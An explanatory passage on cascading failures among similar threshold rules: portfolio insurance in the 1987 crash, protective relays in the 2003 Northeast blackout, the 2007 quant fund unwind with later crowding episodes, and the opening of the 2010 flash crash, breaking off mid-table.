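Kyle, who had worked on the task force's staff, and Obizhaeva used data to estimate the effect of the sales. They argue that the conventional view wrongly treats a day in one market as equivalent to a day in another. They measure "business time" by how often new bets arrive, where a bet is an independent decision to buy or sell. They estimate that a bet arrives about every four minutes in a stock near the bottom of the S&P 500, with $40 million of trading a day, and about every second in the whole US market, so business time runs about 225 times faster in the whole market. Selling 5 percent of a day's volume in the whole market is then like selling 5 percent of that stock's daily volume every day for 225 days.

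Their formula for the fall in price is

fall = 1 − e^(−x), where x = 0.0005 × v^(1/3) × s^(4/3) × q

Here v is the market's daily dollar volume divided by the benchmark stock's, s is the market's daily volatility divided by the stock's, and q is the sales as a percentage of a day's volume. Kyle and Obizhaeva set the constant using more than 400,000 orders that institutions placed from 2001 to 2005 when moving money between managers. For the benchmark stock, selling 1 percent of a day's volume lowers the price by 0.05 percent.

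Over the days of the 1987 crash, portfolio insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and stocks, equal to 67 percent of an average day's combined volume. After adjustment for inflation, v was about 790 and s was 0.675. With these values, the formula gives a fall of 16.77 percent. Without the factor v^(1/3), which comes from the faster business time, it would give about 2 percent.

| Measure, October 1987 | Fall in prices |
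|---|---|
| Conventional estimate | 0.63% |
| Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate | 16.77% |
| Actual fall in the Dow, 14 to 20 October | 32% |

Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimate ranged from 11.87 to 16.77 percent, depending on how many earlier months they used to measure normal volume and volatility. Their formula extrapolates a long way, since the orders it is based on averaged only 4.2 percent of a day's volume. It gives a fall of 10.79 percent for January 2008, when the bank Société Générale sold a rogue trader's positions, close to the actual 9.44 percent fall in European stocks. For the crash of 1929, it gives 46 percent, but the actual fall was 25 percent. Futures dropped suddenly by 22 percent on 22 October 1987 after large sales by the investor George Soros, but the formula gives only 6 percent. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that slow selling softened the fall in 1929, while very rapid selling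 deepened the one on 22 October.

Their result implies a rough gain, which is the further decline that each point of decline caused through insurers' sales. If those sales caused 12 to 17 points of a 32-point fall, the gain was about 0.4 to 0.5. Under the conventional estimate, it was only 0.02. A gain of 0.5 would double a shock, so insurance could have caused half the crash even though it could not cause a crash on its own.

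The other half remains unexplained. If the news justified a 5 percent fall, it would take a total gain of about 0.84 to produce a fall of 32 percent. Margin calls, front-running, and the investors in Shiller's survey who reacted to falling prices could have supplied the rest, but nobody has measured their separate effects. Kyle and Obizhaeva also point to the breakdown of trading. None of these fully explains why markets without portfolio insurance fell as far as the American one, or further.

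The portfolio insurers' small share of the market was poor evidence that they were harmless, because most owners of stock do not trade on a given day. The insurers had to sell to the few investors who had cash ready and were willing to buy. A better test of any group of systems with the same rule is to compare how much they would all sell after a given fall with how much others would buy in the same hours without knowing why the group was selling.

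## Protective relays and a failed alarm in the 2003 Northeast blackout

When a power line disconnects, the electricity it carried shifts almost at once to the remaining lines and pushes them closer to their limits, just as each insurer's sales in 1987 pushed other funds closer to selling. On 14 August 2003 this feedback spread from northern Ohio and cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario.

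The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the fullest account. It puts the lost load, the power customers had been using, at 61,800 megawatts (MW). Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's voluntary rules, published different figures in its *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It reports more than 70,000 MW of lost load, two days without power in some American areas, and up to two weeks of rolling blackouts in Ontario.

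### Why a distance relay can trip a healthy line

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives power through a line, and current is the rate of flow. Under heavy load, current rises and voltage tends to fall. A short circuit, such as a line touching a tree, has the same effects, but much stronger, and can quickly damage equipment. A protective relay detects the change and opens circuit breakers to isolate the line, sometimes in less than a tenth of a second.

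The most common protective relay on transmission lines is the distance relay, which divides voltage by current to get the apparent impedance in ohms. During a short circuit, this value depends on the length of line between the relay and the fault, so a very low value means that the fault is close. Each relay has three zones with separate thresholds. The thresholds below are for an imaginary line with a total impedance of 40 ohms.

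| Zone | What it covers | Delay | Trips below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The nearest 80 percent of the line | None | 32 ohms |
| 2 | The whole line and slightly beyond | Short | 48 ohms |
| 3 | Well beyond the end of the line | 1 to 2 seconds | 100 ohms |

Zone 3 is a backup. If the equipment on a neighbouring line fails to clear a short circuit, zone 3 disconnects the line feeding the fault. To detect such distant faults, zone 3 needs a high impedance threshold, and the impedance measured on a heavily loaded line can fall below it even when there is no fault.

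On a 345-kilovolt (kV) line, the voltage between each wire and the ground is normally about 199 kV. At a current of 1.5 kiloamperes (kA), dividing voltage by current gives 133 ohms, ignoring phase angles (differences in timing between voltage and current). If other lines fail, the current might rise to 2.0 kA and the voltage might drop to 180 kV, which gives 90 ohms. A relay set to trip below 100 ohms would then disconnect the line, which is overloaded but has no fault.

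Suppose four such lines run side by side and share 6 kA equally. One of them short-circuits to a tree and trips, and the other three must then carry 2.0 kA each. Their relays all measure 90 ohms and, as they are set to do, trip all three lines after the delay, so a single short circuit disconnects all four lines.

### The alarm failure

FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, relied on alarms to alert its control room operators when a line tripped or approached its limit. At about 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind it, and the operators received no more alarms. The rest of the computer system kept collecting accurate data, but FirstEnergy had no way to detect that the alarms had stopped.

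At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and its software moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The backup gave no protection against the fault, which was in software that both servers ran. Technicians restarted the main server by 15:08 and found all the expected processes running, but did not check with the operators that alarms were arriving. They learned of the alarm problem only at 15:42, when an operator told them.

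The operators had other warnings. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called about a line that had briefly tripped and reconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. The lack of alarms should also have raised suspicion, because on a typical day scores of routine alarms would have printed in that time, according to the conclusions of NERC's investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*.

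Operators can weaken a cascade by cutting load or redirecting power, so that each line trip causes fewer further trips. Without alarms, FirstEnergy's operators did neither. The alarm failure was separate from the relay trips, and it did not add load to any line or make any relay more sensitive.

### From the first tree to Sammis-Star

At 15:05, just before the first important line tripped, the grid could still withstand any one of more than 800 possible failures. Within 37 minutes, FirstEnergy lost three 345-kV lines.

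| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls |
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:39 to 16:08 | Sixteen 138-kV lines fail around Akron and Cleveland |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star line trips with no short circuit |
| 16:10:38 | Northern Ohio loses its last 345-kV line to Pennsylvania |
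| 16:13 | The cascade is over |

The first three lines tripped because the trees beneath them had grown too tall; none was carrying more than its emergency rating. FirstEnergy cleared trees on a five-year cycle, and a crew was working three spans away when the Hanna-Juniper line made contact. NERC's rules gave an operator 30 minutes after losing a line to make the grid able to survive another failure. Hanna-Juniper tripped 26 minutes after the first line, when FirstEnergy's operators still did not know that the first was out.

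Power then moved onto the smaller 138-kV lines, which heated and sagged into trees or other objects. As they failed, about 600 MW of load in and around Akron lost power. One of these lines, Dale-West Canton, carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55.

Its loss pushed the load on the 345-kV Sammis-Star line above 120 percent of the line's rating. Two seconds later a zone 3 relay tripped the line, although investigators found no short circuit. FirstEnergy rated the line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, or about 2.19 kA at normal voltage. At 120 percent of that current, with voltage at 90.8 percent of normal, the apparent impedance is about 69 ohms, again leaving out phase angles. The relay worked as designed, but it could not distinguish this load from a distant fault by the impedance it measured.

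### How relay trips sped the spread

Over the next four minutes and 41 seconds, zone 3 relays and zone 2 relays with similar settings tripped another thirteen important lines, mostly in Ohio and Michigan. Some of the zone 2 relays in Michigan reached more than twice the length of their lines and had no intentional delay.

The grid settled after each early trip, but with fewer paths left for the power. At 16:09:06 the East Lima-Fostoria Central line in western Ohio tripped, and the flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's area jumped from 200 to 2,300 MW. After northern Ohio lost its last 345-kV line to Pennsylvania, power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit had to travel the other way around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan, which had been at most 350 MW, reached 3,700 MW within about a second. Voltage and frequency then swung so violently that generators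 fell out of step, and the remaining lines and power plants tripped too fast for anyone to intervene. More than 508 generating units at 265 plants shut down.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated that if zone 2 and 3 relays had not tripped the lines, each line might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes, until it sagged into something. With a delay of 15 minutes to an hour, someone might have recognized the danger and cut load. The investigators concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but "greatly expanded and accelerated" its spread.

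It is less certain that FirstEnergy would have used the extra time. Its operators began to suspect at 15:42 that their system was in danger, but they had not cut any load when Sammis-Star tripped 24 minutes later. Operators in neighbouring areas might have acted instead, but they had no clear picture of conditions in Ohio either.

Distance relays also helped to contain the blackout. Two lines between Pennsylvania and New York, 177 and 207 miles long, tripped at 16:10:39 when their relays again responded to a surge as if it were a short circuit. Long lines have high impedance, so their relays have high impedance thresholds even in zone 1, which trips without delay. By 16:10:45 other trips had completed the separation of the Northeast from the rest of the eastern grid, and most areas to the south and west kept their power.

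### Cutting load to save the rest

Automatic load shedding disconnects some customers so that others can keep their power. It is also a threshold rule, but its gain is negative because it moves voltage or frequency back towards normal. One kind typically acts after voltage has been below about 90 percent of normal for several seconds. FirstEnergy had no such system around Cleveland and Akron.

According to the investigators' model, cutting 1,500 MW there before 16:05:57, less than 3 percent of the load eventually lost, would have reduced the load on Sammis-Star from 120 to 101 percent of its rating, and the blackout could have been averted. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* quoted Alison Silverstein, an adviser to the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, as telling reporters that "it would have been a local Ohio problem". The estimate applies to the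 minutes just before Sammis-Star tripped. After that, cutting load could no longer have stopped the cascade.

The other kind of load shedding responds to frequency. North American generators turn in step at 60 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). When load exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Load shedding in New York started at 59.3 Hz, with further blocks of customers at lower frequencies. The last block was supposed to disconnect before the frequency reached 57.5 Hz, where generators trip to avoid damage. This order matters because each generator that trips lowers the frequency further.

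These systems together shed more than 25,000 MW that afternoon, with mixed results. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces broke away with generation and load nearly in balance and kept their power. Much of western New York, with about 5,700 MW of load, also kept its power. The eastern part of the state, including New York City, was nearly 7,000 MW short of generation. *Blackout August 14, 2003 Final Report* (2005), from NYISO, the organisation that operates New York's grid, found that load shedding there worked properly but could not prevent a blackout. The area was dark by about 16:20, even though Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, had automatically cut more than 40 percent of its load.

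For a few seconds, western New York had too much generation. Two large hydroelectric stations in Ontario, with 2,300 MW of output, stayed connected to it just as its own load shedding reduced demand. The frequency rose to 63.4 Hz, and five nuclear units tripped. The rest of Ontario was short of generation. It had already cut 3,000 MW of load and soon cut another 4,800 MW.

Many generators also tripped before load shedding could help them. Some had relays that tripped them at 90 percent of normal voltage or higher, although motors usually keep running until voltage falls to about 70 percent. The investigators saw no reason to set the threshold above 80 percent. Other generators tripped on frequency. Frequency continues to fall for several cycles after load shedding before it recovers, so a generator without enough delay can disconnect just after customers have lost power to keep it running.

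The owners of these plants had good reason to protect expensive machines, and some used the settings that manufacturers recommended. But each plant that disconnected early made conditions worse for the rest. About 80 units had tripped by the time the Northeast separated, and another 431 tripped afterwards. Better settings might have saved parts of the region, but it is impossible to tell how many. Owners gave no useful explanation for 40 percent of the generators that shut down. In New York the swings were so large that the investigators doubted whether even a better balance of generation and load would have been enough.

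### Organisations or devices

NERC attributed the blackout to what people and companies had decided, done or failed to do. It wrote that the causes "did not result from inanimate events" such as a failed alarm program or a tree touching a line. FirstEnergy had not kept its lines clear of trees, had no procedure for telling operators that the alarms had failed, and had not studied how vulnerable the Cleveland area was to low voltage. The Midwest Independent System Operator, which was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's part of the grid, used outdated information about which lines were in service.

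Good evidence supports this view. The first three lines are unlikely to have failed within 37 minutes by chance on a calm day. All three failed because FirstEnergy had not cut back the trees near them enough, and people could have stopped what followed in several ways.

However, NERC's definition of a cause makes the relays look less important than they were. NERC counted a problem as a cause only if it existed before Sammis-Star tripped and was necessary for the blackout. It therefore listed zone 3 relays, the lack of voltage-based load shedding and poorly matched generator settings among "other deficiencies", although these determined how far the blackout spread. Utilities had chosen them long before that afternoon, and choosing a relay threshold is as much an organisational decision as choosing when to cut trees. Blaming organisations rather than devices is therefore fair only if the blame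 includes the organisations that chose the settings.

### How alike the relays were

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force called the zone 2 and 3 relays "the common mode of failure" that accelerated the blackout's geographic spread. But the relays tripped lines one after another, as each trip changed the current and voltage on other lines, rather than in response to a common trigger.

The relays also had different owners, thresholds, delays and reaches. Many regions had stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kV and above, and the two long lines between Pennsylvania and New York had no zone 3. The relays shared the logic of dividing voltage by current and tripping when the result was low, but they were less uniform than solar inverters that all disconnect at one exact frequency.

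Giving relays different thresholds doesn't necessarily prevent a collapse. Suppose the three remaining relays in the earlier four-line example have thresholds of 95, 85 and 60 ohms instead of 100. At 90 ohms, only the first trips. The last two lines must then carry 3 kA each, and if the voltage falls to 170 kV, their relays both measure about 57 ohms and trip as well. The different settings delay the collapse by only one step. But if all three relays had the same lower threshold of 75 ohms, none would trip at 90 ohms, and the lines would stay in service until someone cut load or one of the lines sagged into a tree.

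The relays' exact thresholds affected the order in which lines tripped, and probably where the grid broke apart. The relays were dangerous because none of them could distinguish heavy load from a distant fault, and their thresholds were too close to the values that heavy load produces.

### The relay loadability standard

In February 2004 NERC told utilities to check the zone 3 relays on all lines of 230 kV and above. The joint investigators wanted the review to include important 115-kV and 138-kV lines and any zone 2 relays that reached as far as zone 3. They also asked for automatic load shedding at low voltage wherever studies showed it would help, and for the settings of lines, generators and load shedding to be coordinated.

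Their first recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory. NYISO noted in February 2005 that the United States still had no mandatory national standards, so a company that ignored the rules could cause a blackout hundreds of miles away. Later that year Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission the power to approve and enforce such standards. In March 2010, more than six years after the blackout, the commission approved a mandatory rule on relays and heavy load in its *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010).

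The rule, NERC's *PRC-023-1*, gives owners thirteen ways to comply. Under the first, a line's relays must not trip at or below 150 percent of the highest load the line is rated to carry for about four hours in any season. Owners must test this assuming voltage has fallen to 85 percent of normal.

Suppose the 345-kV line in the example is rated at 1.5 kA. At 85 percent of normal voltage and 150 percent of the rated current, the apparent impedance is 169/2.25, or about 75 ohms. Leaving out phase angles as before, the relay's threshold must be below 75 ohms. The old threshold of 100 ohms would break the rule, and a relay that followed the rule would leave the line connected at 90 ohms.

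The same calculation for Sammis-Star gives a limit of about 51 ohms with FirstEnergy's rating and about 63 ohms with the lower emergency rating that neighbouring operators used. Both are below the 69 ohms estimated for the moment the line tripped, so a relay that met the standard would probably have left the overloaded line in service. The rule might not have kept every line in service, since voltage on East Lima-Fostoria Central had fallen to 80 percent of normal, below the level used in the standard.

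With a lower threshold, the relay can no longer detect some of the distant faults that zone 3 was meant to cover, so owners may need other backup protection. The standard requires them to keep reliable protection against all faults while meeting the limit on load.

It is harder to tell whether such trips have become rarer. Blackouts on this scale are too rare for a comparison before and after 2010 to be informative, and changes in tree cutting, alarms and operator training would also affect how many occur. A better measure would be how often distance relays trip lines that have no fault, relative to how often those lines are heavily overloaded. Without such figures, the case for the standard rests on calculations like the one for Sammis-Star.

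## The losses of quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States lost heavily while the S&P 500 rose by about 1.5 percent. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. The ones that lost the most used computer models to decide what to trade. These funds had different owners and settings, like the relays of 2003, but their models had led them to hold many of the same positions.

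*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) collects the losses that newspapers reported. A main fund at Renaissance Technologies had lost 8.7 percent since the start of the month. By 8 August, Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18 percent, and the largest fund at Tykhe Capital lost about 20 percent. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30 percent in a week. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", though even one such day should never have happened if the bank's risk models had been right.

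### How a market-neutral fund works

Most of these funds were market-neutral, meaning they tried to make money whether the market rose or fell. Such a fund uses a model to rank hundreds or thousands of stocks by predicted return, then buys those near the top and sells short those near the bottom. To sell a stock short, the fund borrows shares and sells them. It must buy them back later, and it profits if the price has fallen by then.

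Suppose a fund owns $100 million of stocks and has sold short another $100 million. If every stock falls by 10 percent, it loses $10 million on the first group and makes $10 million on the second. It profits only when the stocks it owns do better than the ones it has shorted.

That difference is usually small, so funds borrow to enlarge it. Leverage is the total size of the positions on both sides, divided by the fund's own capital. If the fund in the example has $100 million of capital, its leverage is 2:1, and a gain of $2 million in a day is 2 percent of its capital. With $25 million of capital, its leverage is 8:1, and a gain or loss of $2 million is 8 percent.

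### Similar portfolios and more borrowing

Managers who never spoke to each other could easily build similar portfolios. They searched the same historical prices and company accounts, and academic journals had published many of the patterns they found, such as the tendency of stocks that were cheap relative to earnings to do well and of stocks that had risen for six months to keep rising. Many managers also built their portfolios with the same commercial risk models, such as those from MSCI/BARRA and Northfield. Some conventional stock pickers had adopted the same measures.

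The strategies attracted a lot of money. In one hedge fund database, the average fund that bought and shorted stocks grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007. As more funds competed for the same trades, each trade earned less. A simple strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated made an average of 0.57 percent a day before costs in 1998, but only 0.15 percent in 2006. To earn as much in 2006 as in 1998, a fund using it would have needed to raise its leverage from 2:1 to almost 8:1.

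Crowding, in which many investors hold the same positions, therefore increased the possible feedback, because more funds would lose from the same price movement and each had less capital relative to its positions to absorb the loss.

### Simulating a secret strategy

Because the funds kept their trades secret, Khandani and Lo simulated a strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. The amount it invests in stock i is

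wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ)/N

where Rᵢ is the stock's return on the previous day, Rₘ is the average return of all stocks that day, and N is the number of stocks. A negative amount is a short sale. The amounts always add up to zero, so the strategy buys and shorts equal values of stock.

Suppose there are three stocks, and yesterday one rose by 2 percent, one was unchanged and one fell by 2 percent. The strategy shorts the first, ignores the second and buys an equal amount of the third. If the first now falls by 0.5 percent and the third rises by 0.5 percent, the strategy earns 1 percent at 2:1 leverage. If the first instead rises by another 0.5 percent and the third falls by another 0.5 percent, it loses 1 percent.

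The strategy usually makes money because prices tend to reverse after a rush of buying or selling. It loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction for several days, as they might while someone sells off a large portfolio. Its losses can therefore be a sign of an unannounced liquidation.

Khandani and Lo applied the strategy to 3,724 US stocks in 2007, ignoring trading costs. In the table below, the column without borrowing uses 2:1 leverage, at which the fund's own capital covers all the stock it buys.

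| Day in August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy without borrowing | Strategy at 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

From Tuesday to Thursday, the strategy lost 6.85 percent without borrowing, although its daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of only 0.52 percent. With 8:1 leverage, it lost more than a quarter of its capital. It recovered most of this loss on Friday.

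The losses also varied with company size. Over the three days, the strategy lost 9.3 percent among the fourth-smallest tenth of companies and 3.5 percent among the largest tenth, but gained 2.5 percent among the smallest tenth. Large funds had little reason to use such a strategy at either extreme, because the smallest companies' shares are hard to trade in quantity and the largest companies' shares offered almost no profit. This pattern suggests that the losses came from large funds closing their positions in such strategies.

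### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo's explanation, the unwind hypothesis, begins with the losses that many investors took in July 2007 on securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. A bank or fund that held both mortgage securities and a market-neutral stock portfolio may have needed cash, perhaps to meet a margin call. It would have sold the stocks it owned and bought back those it had shorted, because stocks were much easier to sell than mortgage securities.

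The first seller traded quickly, which moves prices further than slow trading does. The stocks that the models favoured fell, and the ones they disliked rose, so every fund with similar positions lost money on both sides of its portfolio. Some of these funds reached their own loss limits or their lenders' borrowing limits, and cut their positions by making the same trades as the first seller. This moved prices further and forced more funds to cut their positions.

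Leverage determines how much each loss makes a fund trade. Suppose a fund with $25 million of capital and $200 million of positions wants to keep its leverage at 8:1. If it loses $1 million, split evenly between its long and short positions, its remaining $24 million supports only $192 million of positions, so it must close $8 million. A fund with the same positions but $100 million of capital and a 2:1 target would close only $2 million after the same loss. Higher leverage thus raises the feedback gain even if the funds hold the same stocks as before.

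The S&P 500 hardly showed any of this on Tuesday and Wednesday because a market-neutral fund that closes its positions buys about as much stock as it sells. The purchases raise some prices and the sales lower others, so the effects largely cancel in an index. The index did fall on Thursday. Khandani and Lo think funds that mainly owned stocks were also selling by then, but that was also the day the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three mortgage-related funds.

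The same simulated stock strategy lost little in the crisis of August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its bonds and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and others had to sell bonds at a loss. The strategy's worst daily loss that month was 1.62 percent, and it gained 6.59 percent the next day. Khandani and Lo suggest that in 1998 fewer firms traded both bonds and stocks in this way, less money was invested in the stock strategies, and funds borrowed less. Any of these differences would have reduced the spread of losses from bonds to stocks.

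### Evidence from individual trades

In a second paper also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. They ranked 1,500 stocks by five common measures, such as the value of a company's assets relative to its share price. If funds were closing portfolios based on these measures, the stocks at the top and bottom of the rankings should have traded unusually heavily. The rankings explained more than 10 percent of the differences in trading activity between stocks in early August, up from no more than 5 percent before July.

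To find out when the selling began, they simulated a faster strategy. Every five minutes, it bought the 10% of stocks that had done worst in the previous five minutes and shorted the 10% that had done best. Market makers trade in roughly this way. They buy from people in a hurry to sell, sell to people in a hurry to buy, and profit when the price settles back.

The trades point to a short unwind on Wednesday 1 August, from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m. The second affected financial companies most. That Monday the five-minute strategy lost money across all stocks for the first time since the data began in July, which suggests that the selling had become too heavy for market makers to absorb.

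On 8 August its average loss per five-minute trade jumped from about 0.01 percent to 0.19 percent. But on four of the five measures used to rank stocks, trading in the highest- and lowest-ranked stocks was not much heavier than earlier in the week, so heavier selling alone could not explain the jump. Khandani and Lo infer that market makers had begun to withdraw after losing money on Monday and Tuesday. Many of these market makers were hedge funds, which had no duty to keep trading, unlike the exchanges' official dealers. With fewer of them active, each forced sale would have moved prices further and caused larger losses at other funds.

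The timing only partly supports this. Khandani and Lo estimate that trades began to have a larger effect on prices in July, and that the effect jumped again on 10 August. By then the market makers would have been gone for two days, and prices were already recovering.

### Selling before the rebound

By the close on Monday 13 August, simulated portfolios based on each of the five measures were within 2 percent of their value on the morning of 8 August. Either the forced sellers had finished, or new investors had noticed that prices were out of line, or both. But a fund gained from the recovery only on the positions it still held.

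Suppose a fund following the daily strategy had 100 of capital and 800 of positions at the close on 6 August, and kept the positions at that size. By Thursday evening it had 72.6 of capital left. It ended the week with 96.3 if it kept its positions through Friday, 84.4 if it halved them on Thursday night, and 72.6 if it closed them all that night.

Even if the fund's managers were willing to hold their positions, its lenders might not have allowed it, because leverage had risen to 11:1, with 800 of positions and 72.6 of capital. No one could have known on Thursday that the selling was almost over, either.

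Investors with spare capital could profit from the forced sales. Without borrowing, a portfolio formed under the daily strategy at the close on 8 August earned 8.2 percent over the next five trading days, but it first lost 4 percent in a day. With 8:1 leverage, that loss would have been 16 percent.

### What nobody has observed

No one has publicly identified the first seller, and there are no data on how much it sold. Nobody can therefore separate the effect of the first sale from that of later sales, which makes it impossible to estimate the gain. For 1987, a rough estimate is possible. There may not have been a single first seller. Khandani and Lo consider it possible that several managers independently decided to borrow less in early August because of the trouble in credit markets, without realising how many others held the same stocks.

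Their account changed as they got better data. In 2007 they placed the start of the main liquidation on 7 August, but in the later paper they found signs of selling from July onward. They also wrote in 2007 that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even those directly involved knew everything. Their simulations cover only US stocks, although Goldman Sachs's asset management arm found signs of similar unwinds in Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe.

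The rebound is the best evidence that forced selling caused the losses. If the models had stopped working, there would have been no reason for prices to return within days. The rebound doesn't show how many funds sold because of the first seller's trades and how many would have sold anyway.

### Crowding since 2007

Later attempts to measure the danger of crowding have had mixed results. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) counted how many competing strategies firms launched in each category each year, and found no direct effect on how much average returns declined after launch. An average can easily miss an event like that of August 2007, which lasted a few days and largely reversed. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) re-examines earlier figures on crashes. Strategies that bet on short-term reversals crashed more often in crowded periods than in uncrowded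 ones (16.9 percent versus 9.2 percent), but strategies that followed price trends crashed less often (10.9 percent versus 28.2 percent). According to the paper, nobody has reproduced these figures, and part of the link could come from using the same returns to measure both crowding and crashes.

Quantitative funds have lost money together again since 2007. According to a Goldman Sachs estimate in MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025), those trading stocks lost 4.2 percent between June and late July 2025, while US stocks rose by about 8 percent. Stocks that many funds had shorted did especially well. MSCI, which sells risk models and measures of crowding, found that stocks in several popular strategies had begun to move together less, a sign that some investors were leaving crowded positions, but it had no data on what the funds held. The losses built up steadily over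 weeks, rather than in three days as in 2007, and the rebound was smaller. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that funds regained about 30 percent of July's losses in the last week of the month.

In 2026 the crowded positions were mostly in companies expected to profit from AI. Mackenzie and Cooper, reporting for Reuters in July, cited Goldman Sachs figures showing that quantitative funds' average gain for the year had fallen from 14.4 percent on 22 June to 10.8 percent. In October quantitative funds lost 3.6 percent and funds run by stock pickers lost 3.5 percent, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. It was the first month in which both groups lost more than 3 percent since Goldman Sachs began keeping these records in 2016.

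The broad index again showed little of the funds' losses. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that an index of market-neutral funds fell 2.48 percent that month, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 fell only 0.87 percent.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a forced sale by the hedge fund Situational Awareness, a large seller in the AI trade. The fund had used 4:1 leverage to hold chip, data-centre and power companies that many other investors also owned. The paper argues that requiring funds to disclose how crowded their positions were could have helped lenders judge whether to allow so much borrowing, but would not have prevented the fall in prices.

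In 2007 the heaviest losses fell on funds that used models, but in 2026 stock pickers and quantitative funds lost money on the same days. From the start of the pandemic to the end of 2025, stock-picking, quantitative and multi-strategy funds had never all lost more than 0.8 percent on the same day, according to Goldman Sachs figures in *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). This happened three times in 2026 by mid-October. Different methods had evidently led to similar holdings. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) argues for this reason that a regulator or fund should measure how similar the trades are, not the models. Funds with entirely different software can still buy the same stocks after good news and sell them after losses.

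## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points between 14:41 and 14:45:28 New York time, then regained almost all of them in the next 15 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) notes that no news could explain such a fall and recovery. Unlike the quantitative funds of 2007, which lost money together because they held the same large positions, the busiest trading programs in the flash crash held very small positions, so they could absorb little of what others wanted to sell.

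Staff at the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator, wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and released the final version on 30 September 2010. The report drew partly on an early version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), who had confidential records of every trade in the futures contract where the crash began. The two are therefore not independent evidence.

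### High-frequency traders and the E-mini

That contract was the E-mini, an S&P 500 future that trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. The E-mini has the highest dollar volume of any US stock index product, and its price usually moves before the prices of the stocks themselves. Nobody in the E-mini market has the duty to keep buying and selling that the New York specialists had in 1987.

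High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very rapidly and keep few contracts for long. Many act as middlemen, like the market makers of 2007. Out of more than 15,000 accounts, Kirilenko and colleagues looked for those that traded constantly but held little, and classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. In the three days before the crash, these 16 accounted for 34 percent of trading volume. But their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on those days or during the crash. The slower middlemen, of whom about 190 were active on a typical day, never held more than 1,500 contracts between them.

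### A selling program that followed volume

Share prices had been falling all day amid worries about European government debt. At 14:32 the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect stocks it owned against a further fall. The program was set to sell contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

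Sellers use such rules because heavy volume usually means many buyers are present, so an order that stays a small share of volume should barely move the price. This reasoning fails when the volume comes from other programs trading the same contracts back and forth.

Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, high-frequency traders buy whatever the program sells, and each of those contracts changes hands five more times within the minute.

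| Minute | Program sells | Resales | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 4,500 | 15,400 |
| 2 | 1,386 | 6,930 | 18,316 |
| 3 | 1,648 | 8,240 | 19,888 |
| 4 | 1,790 | 8,950 | 20,740 |

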